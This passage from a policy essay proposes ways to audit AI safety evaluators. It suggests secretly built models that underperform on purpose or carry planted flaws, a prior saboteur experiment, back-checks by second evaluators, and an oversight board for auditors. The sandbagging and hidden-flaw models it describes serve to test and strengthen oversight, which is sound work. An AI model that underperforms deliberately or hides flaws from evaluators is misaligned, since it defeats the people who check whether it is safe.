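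Government institutes could start with planted problems. The British institute helped build the underperforming models, and an institute could use similar models to test third-party evaluators without any AI company's permission. It would have to keep making new ones in secret, because evaluators can practise on public models. Sheshadri and colleagues have released theirs, which is good for research but makes those models less suitable for testing evaluators.

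Testing a company's internal team is harder, because someone has to plant a flaw in a version of the company's own model. In the saboteur experiment, Anthropic researchers were involved in both planting the flaws and searching for them. That was reasonable for a first trial, but the TSA's experience suggests that a separate office should plant them. A safety board could commission embedded evaluators to do this without warning the internal team. The evaluators would need a sealed record of every flawed model and a reliable way to stop the company from releasing one or using it for real work.

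A second evaluator could do back-checks if the first evaluator did not choose it and the company gave it the same access. Embedded evaluators could randomly sample a company's internal transcripts, with protections for private data. Reviews of later discoveries need the least cooperation because outsiders already report many flaws in public models, but reviewers would still need the original evaluation report to see what the evaluators missed.

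The body that Brundage and colleagues propose to oversee auditors could take on much of this work. They model it on the board that oversees American companies' financial auditors, and the government would approve its standards. They want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund the public assessments of audit quality. It would be better to rely on the other funders than on the AI companies, whose money would bring back some of the dependence that these tests are supposed to expose.
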